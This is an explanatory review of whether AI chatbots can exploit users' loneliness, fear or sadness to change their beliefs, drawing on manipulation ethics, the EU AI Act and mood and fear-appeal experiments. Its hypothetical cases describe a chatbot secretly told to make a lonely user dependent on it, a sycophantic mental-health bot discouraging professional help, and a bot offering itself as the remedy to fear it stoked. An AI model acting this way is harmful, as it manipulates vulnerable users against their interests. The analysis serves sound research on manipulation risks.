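# Whether persuasive AI systems can exploit users' emotional states to change their beliefs

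## What exploiting an emotional state would involve

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, for advice on private matters, and some are lonely, frightened or exhausted when they ask. Suppose a woman writes late in the evening that she feels alone and has nobody to talk to, and asks what to do. Suppose also that the company running the chatbot earns more when users come back, and has secretly instructed the chatbot to make them depend on it. A reply meant to help her would probably encourage her to ring a friend, but one meant to serve the company could present the chatbot as the only confidant she needs and could mention the shyness she has told it about. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, use a similar case to explain what they mean by emotional manipulation.

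A chatbot's "aim" can simply be an instruction from the operator or a habit it acquired in training because the habit raised some score. It remains an open question what a user's loneliness adds to the chatbot's influence. A lonely user might accept the idea that a program understands her better than her friends do, even if she might laugh at it on a better day. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied parts of this question in experiments on mood, frightening messages, stress and lost sleep, and in cases of false confession. Distress here means any strongly unpleasant emotional state, such as fear, grief, loneliness or despair, whether brief or lasting.

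### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, often while hiding its aim. This distinction comes largely from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper calls output rationally persuasive if it is likely to "shape, reinforce, or change" beliefs, preferences or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it is likely to have the same effect by exploiting mental biases and shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar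 and colleagues, 2026) kept this distinction. Shen and colleagues put more weight on concealment, defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in beliefs, desires or emotions.

Some emotional appeals are manipulative and others are not. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that it isn't obviously manipulative to show people graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, or to ask someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do, though both work through people's feelings. Guilt trips and nagging happen openly, yet most people would call them manipulative, so concealment alone cannot explain what makes influence manipulative.

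In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. An emotion falls short when it does not suit the situation. This account covers a chatbot that persuades a user, without evidence, that her friends have dropped her. It fits less well with the woman in the opening case, whose loneliness may suit her situation. That chatbot only needs to be present while she feels lonely and offer a conclusion that the feeling does not support. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition fits her case better, because it includes playing on a supposed weakness of the target as well as deception. Michael Cholbi has added a version that applies to exhaustion, in which people form intentions at odds with their considered values because something has worn down their resistance.

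Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or reasoning while they are being influenced, and outcome harm is any bad result of the new belief or action. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm. A chatbot that invents a terrifying story to get a reluctant man to see a doctor has manipulated him, even if the doctor finds and treats a problem. Honest persuasion can also end badly. In one of their examples, a system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder. Most experiments record how far a belief moved, which doesn't directly measure either harm, since good arguments can also move a belief a long way.

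### What European law prohibits

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act come close to this case. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. This must lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, and that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, and it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

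A passing emotional state is not among the vulnerabilities covered by Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act. In its February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission excludes loneliness and grievances "that may be experienced by any person" from (b), though exploiting them may still fall under (a). This boundary produces some odd results. Long-term mental impairment can count as a disability and temporary unemployment as an economic situation, so a system that preyed on a man terrified by losing his job might breach (b) because he was unemployed, but not because he was terrified.

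The Commission's examples under (a) include background sounds or images that raise anxiety and distress, and a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. The manipulation need not be intentional. The Commission treats distorted belief-formation as one way of impairing a decision, but the ban applies only if a decision and significant harm (actual or likely) follow. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These concern tools that undress people in pictures and the AI-assisted creation of child sexual abuse material, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*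 press release, so they do not change the position on emotional states.

### Where the feeling comes from, and whether the belief is real

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, separate incidental affect, such as a mood unrelated to the judgement being made, from integral affect, which is part of how a person sees the thing they are judging. A patient in *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making*, a 2019 review, has both. He is afraid because of his diagnosis, and he is still angry after an argument with his wife. The anger is an incidental emotion because he already feels it and its cause is unrelated to any message he then receives. If a leaflet or a chatbot's reply frightens him further, the added fear is a message-induced emotion.

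His original fear of the cancer is neither incidental nor message-induced, because it came before any message but concerns the message's subject. The same is true of the lonely woman asking about her loneliness, and probably of many people who take their troubles to a chatbot. Evidence about such feelings is hard to find because mood experiments deal mainly with incidental emotion, and studies of emotional messages deal with the message-induced kind. Västfjäll and colleagues found that research on incidental affect and research on integral affect had seldom overlapped. A conversation can mix these kinds of emotion, since a system can pick up on a feeling in one reply and deepen it in the next. The distinction also affects what counts as a mistake. Anger at a spouse has no bearing on which treatment to choose, but fear of the disease carries information about what is at stake, so a belief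 that changes with that fear is not necessarily mistaken.

A person can comply with a suggestion, going along with it outwardly, without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a patient agrees to take a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses, though he remains unconvinced that taking it is the best course. If a person internalises a suggested belief, they come to hold it and keep it after the pressure ends.

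Chatbot users can also comply without changing their beliefs. Someone may type that the system is right because she is tired of the argument, or move a slider towards the answer she thinks the experimenter wants. Two ratings taken ten minutes apart cannot distinguish this from a real change of belief. It is better to have someone with no stake in the answer ask her again some days later, or to observe whether she acts on the belief when doing so has a downside for her.

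### Four links in the claim

For a chatbot to change a belief by exploiting an emotional state, four things have to be true together:

1. The system detects the state or produces it.
2. The state makes the person easier to move.
3. The system's message uses the state.
4. The new belief outlasts the state.

Detecting a user's emotional state seems to be the easy part, since people often say how they feel. El-Sayed and colleagues list adapting to a user's sentiment among the features that help a system persuade, and cite an earlier dialogue system whose conversations became shorter and more persuasive when it did so. They also list ways to produce an emotional state, such as fearmongering, which means exaggerating or inventing dangers.

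It is much less clear whether distress makes people easier to persuade, and most of the dispute is about this question. El-Sayed and colleagues list mental state as a moderator, meaning a factor that makes a message more or less effective, and give loneliness as their example. Their evidence for loneliness is thin. They cite a study in which lonely people shared slightly more information with companion agents, but sharing information with an agent is quite different from believing what it says. They also note that anger sometimes makes people argue back while guilt makes them readier to agree, so a finding about one unpleasant feeling may not apply to distress as a whole.

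Suppose a frightened user and a calm one read the same paragraph of statistics from a chatbot, and the frightened user changes their belief more. Fear affected how persuasive the statistics were, but the chatbot did not make use of it. Exploitation in the full sense requires a message that depends on the user's emotional state, which can be shown by comparing a version of the system that can respond to how the person feels with one that cannot. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that fearmongering may work better on people prone to anxiety, which is plausible, but they offer this as an illustration, not a measured result.

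The last requirement is that the new belief lasts. The woman may agree at midnight and find the whole idea silly at breakfast. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI advice changed people's beliefs and the changes persisted after the AI was gone, so lasting change is possible in general. Beliefs adopted in distress may not last as well, though. They might fade as the distress fades, or return whenever it does. Even a belief that lasts one night can harm her if she cancels an appointment or sends somebody money before morning, so finding that these beliefs fade would weaken the claim about belief change but wouldn't show that the conversation was safe.

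### New beliefs and beliefs the user brought

In El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, "change" covers giving a person a belief she did not have, while "reinforce" covers making her surer of one she already held. One of their examples of psychological harm is a mental health chatbot that keeps validating a user's sense that nobody truly understands her situation, and so, without anyone intending it, persuades her not to seek professional help. The chatbot reinforces her existing sense of being misunderstood, and may also give her a new belief about professional help.

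To strengthen a belief the user already holds, a system needs no hidden aim and little skill, only sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Distressed people also tend to have bleak thoughts already, and a sycophantic system can simply affirm them. In such cases it is harder to say that the person came to believe something she would have resisted when calm, because she never resisted it. She might have doubted it on a better day, and the chatbot's agreement may have kept her from doing so, but she might just as easily have become more convinced on her own.

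Standard measures don't distinguish between changing someone's mind and strengthening a view they already hold. They calculate belief change as the difference between a person's rating of a claim before and after a message, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A move from 45 to 55 takes someone from doubting a claim to leaning towards it, while a move from 80 to 90 only strengthens an existing belief, yet both count as 10 points in the average. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points, so a study of people who already hold a belief strongly may find little change because their ratings have little room to rise.

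### A worked comparison

A hypothetical experiment on one claim has four groups. Half the participants are calm and half are distressed. Within each half, some read a neutral text on an unrelated subject and the rest talk to a chatbot that argues for the claim. The table gives invented numbers for each group's average belief change, in points.

| Invented data | Neutral text | Chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
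|---|---|---|---|
| Calm people | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Distressed people | 2 | 13 | 11 |

Ratings drift a little even when nobody argues for anything, because people answer the same question differently the second time, and distressed people may drift more. Subtracting the drift leaves 8 points for the chatbot's effect on calm people and 11 for its effect on distressed people. The share due to distress is the gap between those two effects:

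(13 − 2) − (9 − 1) = 3 points.

So 8 of the 11 points would have happened anyway. Comparing only the two chatbot groups gives 13 − 9 = 4, which is one point too high because it includes the extra drift.

Without the calm groups, the experiment would still show that the chatbot moved distressed people by 11 points more than neutral text did, but not how much their distress contributed to that effect. If calm people would also have moved by 11 points, distress contributed nothing. If they would have moved by 14, distress reduced the effect. If they would not have moved at all, the whole effect depended on distress. The result is consistent with all three possibilities, and adding more distressed participants would not help to choose between them.

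Even the full design shows only that the emotional state made people easier to persuade. Testing whether the chatbot's messages used that state also requires comparing a system that can respond to feelings with one that cannot.

The 3-point figure also takes many more people to measure than the 11-point figure, because it is much smaller and combines four noisy averages instead of two. If ratings scatter equally in every group, measuring it with the same precision relative to its size takes about 27 times as many people per group as a two-group study of the 11-point figure, and twice as many groups.

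Researchers can recruit people who are already distressed, but these people may differ from calm ones in age, health, prior beliefs or how much company they have, and any of these differences could account for the 3 points. Randomly assigning people to a distressing experience avoids this problem. However, ethics limits how distressing the experience can be, and a sad film is much less distressing than a bereavement. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure of the cause when the distress is mild, but much less sure when it is severe.

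## Experiments on people already in a good or bad mood

Psychologists have tested whether mood affects persuasion by putting people in a good or bad mood, giving them a message on an unrelated subject, and then asking for their opinion. The mood is an incidental emotion, so these experiments show its effect when nobody has designed the message around it. In the best-known ones, people in a worse mood were less persuaded by weak arguments than cheerful people were. This counts against the idea that unhappiness makes people gullible, but the result depends on how bad the mood is, when it starts, and whether the person can give the message their attention.

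### Why a mood might matter

Much of this research relies on dual-process theories, in which people judge a message either by thinking through its arguments or by using a shortcut, such as how likeable or expert the speaker seems. The most influential is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message, and people do more of it when they are motivated and able to. According to *Emotion and persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2015), opinions formed with more thought last longer and influence behavior more.

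Researchers measure how much people think about a message by writing a strong and a weak version of it and comparing the average opinions of the people who read each. The gap is large when readers weigh the arguments, because they come up with supporting thoughts about the strong version and objections to the weak one, and small when they don't. A mood that makes people think less about a message makes them easier to persuade with weak arguments and harder to persuade with strong ones, so there may be no general answer to whether sad people are "more persuadable".

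In Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's affect-as-information account, people treat their feelings as evidence. Someone who is asked about a proposal may consult how she feels and mistake her bad mood for dislike of the proposal. She would then agree less than a happy person, however good the arguments were. She may also take the bad mood as a sign that something in her situation is wrong. She then becomes more careful in general, including about the message, so strong arguments persuade her more and weak ones less.

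A mood should lose its influence once a person attributes it to something irrelevant. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) reported that people interviewed by telephone were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones, but that the difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather. The telephone study had 84 participants spread over at least four conditions, too few to show how large such effects are. *Negative Affect as a Danger Signal*, a doctoral dissertation by Hughes (2006), describes a similar finding on persuasion from a 1994 study by Sinclair, Mark and Clore, who used the weather to vary people's mood. When they pointed out that weather can affect mood, only the quality of the arguments still affected persuasion.

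Three other accounts lead to different expectations. Unhappy thoughts may use up attention, leaving less for the message. People in a bad mood may also want to feel better, and so pay attention only to what might cheer them up, which psychologists call mood repair. According to the self-validation account, feeling happy after thinking about a message makes people trust their thoughts, while feeling sad makes them doubt those thoughts. A sad person who has just spotted the flaws in a weak argument would therefore rely on those objections less than a happy person would, and be more persuaded.

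The table shows how a sad person should respond on each account, compared with someone in a better mood.

| Account | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Bad mood mistaken for an opinion | Less persuaded | Less persuaded |
| Bad mood taken as a sign of a problem | More persuaded | Less persuaded |
| Sad thoughts use up attention | Less persuaded | More persuaded |
| Mood repair, gloomy message | Less persuaded | More persuaded |
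| Mood repair, cheering message | More persuaded, or no difference | Less persuaded, or no difference |
| Self-validation (sadness follows the message) | Less persuaded | More persuaded |

An experiment with only one version of a message cannot distinguish between these accounts. For example, if sad people agree less with a weak message, they may have mistaken their mood for an opinion or examined the arguments more closely.

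### Strong and weak arguments for a higher fee

*Mood and persuasion: A cognitive response analysis* (Bless, Bohner and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 162 female students. Three of the four researchers describe them more fully in a review chapter, *Mood and persuasion* (Schwarz, Bless and Bohner, 1990).

In the first experiment, 87 women spent 15 minutes writing a vivid description of a pleasant or unpleasant event in their lives, supposedly to help with the construction of a questionnaire. They then listened to a recording that argued for an increase in student services fees, using either strong or weak arguments. The researchers told some of them that the study was about language comprehension, so that nothing prompted them to judge the arguments. A control group gave its opinion without hearing a message or writing about an event. These are the averages for the control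 group and for the women who thought the study was about language:

| Group | Approval of the increase (1 to 9) | Recommended fee (deutschmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.3 | 48.44 |
| Good mood, strong arguments | 4.6 | 51.11 |
| Good mood, weak arguments | 4.7 | 56.43 |
| Bad mood, strong arguments | 5.4 | 54.00 |
| Bad mood, weak arguments | 3.0 | 48.75 |

Women in a bad mood who heard strong arguments approved of the increase more than the control group did, but those who heard weak arguments did not. Among women in a good mood, approval shifted by about the same amount whether the arguments were strong or weak. The thoughts the women wrote down afterwards fit this pattern. In the bad-mood groups, 31% of thoughts were favourable after strong arguments and 6% after weak ones, compared with 14% and 16% in the good-mood groups.

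The happy women were able to judge the arguments. When the researchers asked how strong the arguments were, women in both moods rated the weak ones at about 3.5 out of 9 and the strong ones at about 6. When the researchers told other happy participants to pay attention to the arguments, only the strong version persuaded them. In a 1989 study by Diane Mackie and Leila Worth, happy readers scrutinised a message as closely as other readers did when they could take as long as they liked. Chatbot users can usually take their time too, but they don't have to.

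In a second experiment, Bless and colleagues repeated the procedure with 75 women, but had half of them solve simple sums while they listened. The earlier pattern returned among the women who only listened. Solving sums stopped the women in a bad mood from responding differently to strong and weak arguments. It made no difference to the happy women, who had apparently not been weighing the arguments anyway.

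People in a low mood needed attention to examine arguments with extra care, and a few sums were enough to use it up. A woman who is grieving and also looking after small children might therefore accept a poor argument from a chatbot that she would have rejected on a quieter day. She would also benefit less from a good argument, such as a sound reason to see a doctor. Overload makes her less able to reject bad reasoning, but it doesn't make her easier to persuade in general.

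The sums used to distract participants had nothing to do with why they were sad, but in real distress the worry itself may take up a person's attention. Schwarz and colleagues point out that the unpleasant events used in experiments have limited consequences and usually cannot be changed, so participants have little reason to dwell on them. They also cite evidence that strong fear, whether temporary or chronic, disrupts people's processing of persuasive messages. Lost sleep might limit scrutiny in a similar way. It is plausible that mild sadness makes people more careful and severe distress makes them less so, but neither of the 1990 experiments included anyone in severe distress.

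### How sad the sad participants were

On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good), the women in the "bad mood" groups rated their mood at 6.1 on average in the first experiment and 5.5 in the second, both above the midpoint of 5. The happy groups averaged 7.0 and 6.4. In effect, Bless and colleagues compared cheerful students with students in a fairly ordinary mood.

Experiments that compared happy people with a neutral group support the same conclusion. Mackie and Worth found that people whose mood they had not altered distinguished between strong and weak arguments, while happy people made much less of a distinction when their reading time was limited. The evidence that a good mood reduces scrutiny is therefore stronger than the evidence that a bad mood increases it. A chatbot might be more likely to persuade users with a weak argument if it flattered them than if it saddened them.

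Hughes tried to replicate the experiment with 183 people, each in a neutral or a negative mood, who read a strong or a weak message in favour of a compulsory statistics course. Readers in a neutral mood perceived the strong message as stronger than the weak one, but readers in a negative mood did not. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unhappiness sharpens judgement. It doesn't directly contradict the German result, because it concerns how strong the arguments seemed, which mood had not affected in the German experiments. But it is a reason not to treat it as settled that sad people judge arguments more carefully.

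Sad people may also pay careful attention to the wrong things, such as how many others have donated. In an experiment in *Affect and persuasion* (Bohner, Crow and colleagues, 1992), a fake test result put people in a good or bad mood, and then a woman asked them to donate money for disabled students. She gave either a good reason (wheelchair ramps) or a poor one (a separate library), and showed them a list of either 2 or 19 earlier donors. Schwarz and colleagues report that when the reason was poor and the list was short, 25% of the people in a bad mood gave, compared with 100% of those in a good mood. With the same poor reason and the long list, 88% of the people in a bad mood gave.

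People in a bad mood looked for more information, and the apparent agreement of others overcame their doubts about the reason. Schwarz and colleagues think this happens when a message contains too little to judge it by. The 64 participants were split into eight groups, so the 25% is two people out of eight, and the percentages are very uncertain. The experiment measured giving, and people can comply with a request without changing their beliefs.

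### When the mood comes after the message

In most of these experiments, the mood came before the message and probably lasted until people gave their opinion. In 1991, Bless, Mackie and Schwarz separated these stages by putting some participants in a good or bad mood before the message and others afterwards, just before asking for their opinion. They included a 15-minute delay so that a mood from before the message would wear off.

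When the mood came before the arguments, the gap in approval between strong and weak arguments was 2.2 points for people in a bad mood and 0.2 for people in a good mood, on the same nine-point scale as before. When the mood came after the arguments, the pattern reversed, with a gap of 1.5 points for people in a bad mood and 3.6 for people in a good mood. Being put in a bad mood after hearing the arguments made people less responsive to their quality.

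Schwarz and colleagues suggest that happy people fell back on a general impression, such as that the arguments had been good, while sad people recalled more of the details and so gave more moderate opinions. Another possible explanation is self-validation, the idea that happiness makes people more confident in their own thoughts. In a 2007 experiment by Pablo Briñol, Petty and Jamie Barden, students first read strong or weak arguments for requiring everyone on campus to carry an identification card, then recalled a happy or sad episode. Happy students were more persuaded than sad ones by the strong arguments and less persuaded by the weak ones. They also reported more confidence in their thoughts about the message, which statistically accounted for the effect of mood on their opinions.

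The order of events could matter in the same way in a conversation with a chatbot. Suppose a user reads a poor argument, thinks of two good objections, and then becomes upset when the conversation turns to her divorce. On the self-validation account, she might then trust her objections less, even though nobody has answered them. But in a long exchange, sadness that follows one message also precedes the next, so it could weaken her confidence in earlier objections while making her more critical of later messages. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

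### Gloomy and cheering messages

The fee experiments used a message that students had little reason to enjoy. Happy people might have paid little attention to it because they wanted to stay happy. Duane Wegener, Petty and Stephen Smith tested this in 1995 with an uplifting message and a depressing one. Happy people examined the uplifting message closely and the depressing one much less. Sad people examined both, which suggests that the earlier contrast between happy and sad people was partly due to the topic.

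*Mood and Information Processing* (Handley and Lassiter, 2002) used materials from the same experiment but found a different result for sad people. Both happy and sad participants paid closer attention to the arguments when the message was uplifting, but sad participants did so only if the researchers had given them no expectation about how the message would make them feel. The finding supports mood repair, but the effect seems easy to disturb.

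Related evidence comes from people whose low mood was not induced by an experimenter. In 1996 Daniel Lassiter and colleagues sorted participants by their scores on a standard depression questionnaire and showed them videos of a woman behaving in a sad, neutral or elated way. Compared with other participants, those with high scores picked out fewer separate actions and remembered less when the woman was sad or neutral. They took in more when she was elated. The task measured attention, and nobody in the videos was trying to persuade them.

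If mood repair works this way in conversation, a lonely user would look least closely at replies that match her gloom. She would examine a chatbot's claim that her friends had lost interest less closely than a claim that they missed her, and might leave the first unchallenged. But the results for sad people conflict, and none of the messages tested was about the person's own life.

### Anger, fear and sadness

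Unpleasant feelings differ in their effects, and studies of anger contradict each other. Moons and Mackie (2007) found that angry people examined arguments more closely than people in a neutral mood, while Tiedens and Linton (2001) found that they examined them less closely than worried people. According to Petty and Briñol, both can be right because anger is unpleasant but also makes people feel certain. Briñol and colleagues (2014) tested this by having angry or surprised participants complete words related either to thinking or to feeling. Angry participants paid less attention to argument quality than surprised ones after the thinking words, and more after the feeling words. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) pooled the research and found that the average effect of anger on attitudes was close to zero, though anger was more persuasive alongside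 strong arguments.

Sadness and fear tend to come with doubt, so they should leave people less sure of what they already think. Yoel Inbar and Thomas Gilovich found in 2011 that when people estimated a number, those feeling anger or another emotion linked to certainty stayed closer to their own starting point than those feeling fear or sadness. This suggests that frightened people may be more willing to move away from their first idea, though estimating a number is very different from deciding whether a friend can be trusted. Strong emotional activation can give people the energy to think about a message, but it can also reduce thinking when they find the activation stressful and hard to handle.

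The experiment that comes closest to exploiting an emotional state matched the message to the feeling. In 2004, David DeSteno, Petty and colleagues made people sad or angry, then gave them arguments that described either sad or infuriating consequences of not adopting a new policy. The arguments persuaded people more when the consequences matched their feeling. The match made those consequences seem more likely, which statistically explained the effect. The effect appeared only among people who scored high on a measure of how much they enjoy thinking hard.

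Careful thought may not protect sad people from persuasion, because they may think hard about a gloomy claim and come up with gloomy reasons to believe it. Schwarz and colleagues found no sign of this bias in their own experiments, but noted that it may be more likely when the subject is a person's marriage or view of herself. Distressed users bring these subjects to chatbots, and experiments on student fees are weak evidence about them.

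### Emotion and belief in false headlines

*Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) examines belief in factual claims, which bears more directly on what a chatbot could make someone believe than opinions about a campus policy do. Its evidence about the emotions people happened to feel is easy to confuse with its evidence about what happened when the researchers told people to rely on emotion.

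In the study of felt emotion, 409 Americans rated how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, then judged the accuracy of 20 news headlines, half of them false. People with stronger emotions, whether pleasant or unpleasant, rated the false headlines as more accurate. The exceptions were feeling interested, alert, determined and attentive. On a scale from 1 to 4, the statistical model's predicted rating for false headlines was 1.50 for people with the lowest negative emotion scores and 2.45 for those with the highest. Ratings of true headlines barely varied.

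This is a sizeable difference, and it seems to contradict the experiments in which low mood made people more sceptical. However, the researchers did not change anyone's mood, so something else, such as careless answering, may explain both the feelings and the beliefs. Most people give low ratings to feelings such as "scared" and to the accuracy of false headlines, so somebody who clicks at random would score unusually high on both.

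Martel and colleagues consider a version of this objection and reply that inattention should also have produced a link with feelings such as "alert" and "attentive". This reply is only partly convincing, because people probably rate those items higher to begin with, so random clicking would not raise their ratings in the same way.

The other part of the research was four experiments with 3,884 participants in total. The researchers told some participants to rely on emotion when judging headlines and others to rely on reason. Three of the experiments also had a control group that received neither instruction. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). False headlines averaged 2.20 in the control condition and 2.32 in the emotion condition. Martel and colleagues describe this as a 10% increase in belief, measured from the bottom of the scale. The difference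 is about 2.4% of the scale's full range. Ratings of true headlines did not differ significantly, and telling people to rely on reason did not reduce belief in false headlines compared with the control condition.

Participants received their instructions at random, so these experiments can show cause and effect, but only for instructions about how to judge. Participants in the emotion condition didn't have to feel any particular emotion. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. The effect was also absent in the fourth experiment, which recruited 1,175 people through a different online platform, possibly because they followed the instructions less closely. The researchers replaced the analysis they had registered in advance because they concluded that it could give biased results.

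The experiments support the claim that people who rely on their feelings believe false headlines slightly more. A chatbot might encourage a user to do this by asking what her heart tells her. But the experiments did not test whether distress makes people rely on their feelings.

### Emotional priming

Emotional priming means showing someone an emotional word, face or picture, often too briefly to notice, so that it affects how they judge something else. If it worked reliably on beliefs, a system could influence a user without making an argument or putting her in a recognisable mood. Priming research as a whole has a poor reputation, because other laboratories could not reproduce several famous results in which a few words seemed to change how people behaved.

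The best-supported results concern simple likes and dislikes. Petty and Briñol describe many experiments in which people come to like something more after seeing it with pleasant things, and less after seeing it with unpleasant ones. In a 2009 series by Christopher Jones, Russell Fazio and Michael Olson, participants liked cartoon characters more after seeing them briefly beside pictures that aroused pleasant feelings. Critics of the earliest experiments, done in the 1950s, suspected that participants had guessed what the researchers wanted. Later experimenters disguised the purpose and measured attitudes in what looked like a separate study, and still found the effect.

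The effect is clearest for things people have no opinion about yet. In 1970, Mark Zanna and colleagues found that pairing did not change attitudes towards things people already liked or disliked. A chatbot might therefore make a user warm to an unfamiliar product by mentioning it during pleasant exchanges, but the same method would probably do little to change her opinion of her sister.

There is much less evidence that priming affects responses to arguments. In a study reported in 2013, Jeffrey Huntsinger played people happy or sad music, then flashed emotional words on a screen too briefly for them to notice. He reported that people relied more on their thoughts about a message when the words matched the music. Hughes expected the depth of people's thinking to differ between hidden emotional cues and an openly unpleasant experience, but found no such difference. Neither result shows that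 a hidden cue can make someone accept a claim they would otherwise reject.

### Mild moods and recorded messages

According to *Affective Ingredients*, a later review chapter, much of the research on how feelings alter thinking concerns mild, everyday happy and sad moods. To make people sad, researchers had them recall an unpleasant memory, for example, or watch a five-minute film about children with cancer. Schwarz and colleagues warn that severe depression often leaves people with no motivation to work on a task, so its effects may differ in kind from those of a low mood. Extrapolating from mild moods to stronger ones is risky because the theories allow the effect to change direction.

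Most of the participants were students, and in the 1990 experiments all of them were women. Those experiments had roughly ten people in each group, so they could detect only large differences, and small samples tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Some studies took place outside the laboratory. In 1988 Gerd Bohner had a woman ask 52 users of a public telephone in a German city to let her go first. Half of them had found a coin in the booth beforehand. Giving a plausible reason for the request raised agreement from 39% to 92% among people who had found nothing, but only from 50% to 75% among those who had found a coin. The pattern resembles the laboratory results, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

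The experiments also used short, fixed messages about matters such as fees or examinations, and researchers usually measured opinions within minutes. A recording could not respond when a listener rejected a weak argument, but a chatbot can reply to her objection, offer another argument, or return to the subject an hour later when she is more tired. Sadness might help her reject the first attempt and still leave her worse off by the tenth, and experiments with a single message cannot detect that.

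## Experiments on messages that arouse fear, anger or guilt

An emotional appeal arouses a feeling and then offers a belief or an action that should relieve it. An anti-smoking advertisement might show a diseased lung and then give a helpline number, or a charity might describe a hungry child and then ask for ten pounds. The message itself causes the emotion, whereas the incidental moods in the previous section had other causes. Across many experiments, frightening messages persuaded people somewhat better than milder messages or none, guilt had a smaller effect, and anger left attitudes almost unchanged on average. Most of these experiments compared different messages rather than frightened and calm people, so they are only indirect evidence on whether distress makes someone easier to persuade.

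### Fear and the way out of it

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking, describes the usual assumption that a threat frightens people, they want the fear to stop, and the message presents a way to avert the threat.

The best-known account of why fear appeals sometimes fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) explains that people's reactions depend on the balance between perceived threat and perceived efficacy. Perceived threat is how serious people think the danger is and how likely they think it is to affect them. Perceived efficacy is whether they think the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they think they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People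 who feel threatened try to control the danger if they see a workable remedy, so they accept the message. If they see no remedy, they try to control their fear instead, for example by refusing to think about the threat or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found in 1953 that anxious audiences might stop paying attention, turn against the communicator, or forget the message and play down the threat. Suppose a man reads that his chest pain could be heart disease, and the message only describes how people die. The quickest way to relieve his fear is to decide that the writer is scaremongering. If the message also said that a clinic could test him tomorrow, he could book an appointment instead.

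In this model, the remedy only has to seem workable. A chatbot could tell a lonely user that she will end up alone, then offer its own company as a remedy that is easy to adopt because she only has to keep typing.

There is less evidence for the model's account of denial than for the value of a remedy. Moussaoui and colleagues gave 230 adults in Mexico and Chile one of three versions of a Red Cross course on unhealthy habits. One version described only the dangers, and the other two added advice on how to change, either before or after the dangers. People's intentions to change did not differ between the versions. Those who avoided thinking about the risks had weaker intentions, as the model predicts. However, people with more confidence in the remedy and in themselves scored higher on denial, the opposite of what the model predicts.

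### How much frightening messages persuade

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, averaging results from 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. In each sample, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), which means the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary.

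To express this effect in points on a scale from 0 to 100, we have to assume a standard deviation. If it is 25 points, meaning about two thirds of people are within 25 points of the average, the effect is 0.29 × 25, or about 7 points. If it is 20 points, the effect is about 6 points. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who got the frightening message would be the more persuaded of the two about 58% of the time.

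Those 7 points probably overstate the effect of fear itself. When an experiment had several possible comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred one that had received no message, so the difference includes any effect the same facts and advice would have had in a calm tone. Experiments with at least three levels of frightening content test the effect of fear more directly. Across 21 samples from such experiments, the most frightening messages did no better than the moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), but the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

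In the 71 of 248 samples that measured how afraid people felt, the messages increased fear (by 1 standard deviation) much more than persuasion (by 0.30 standard deviations).

### Remedies, one-off decisions and unfamiliar subjects

Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) examined which kind of efficacy matters. They analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, using only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Most of the experiments were the same as in the earlier analysis, so their overall effect of 0.31 does not independently confirm the earlier figure.

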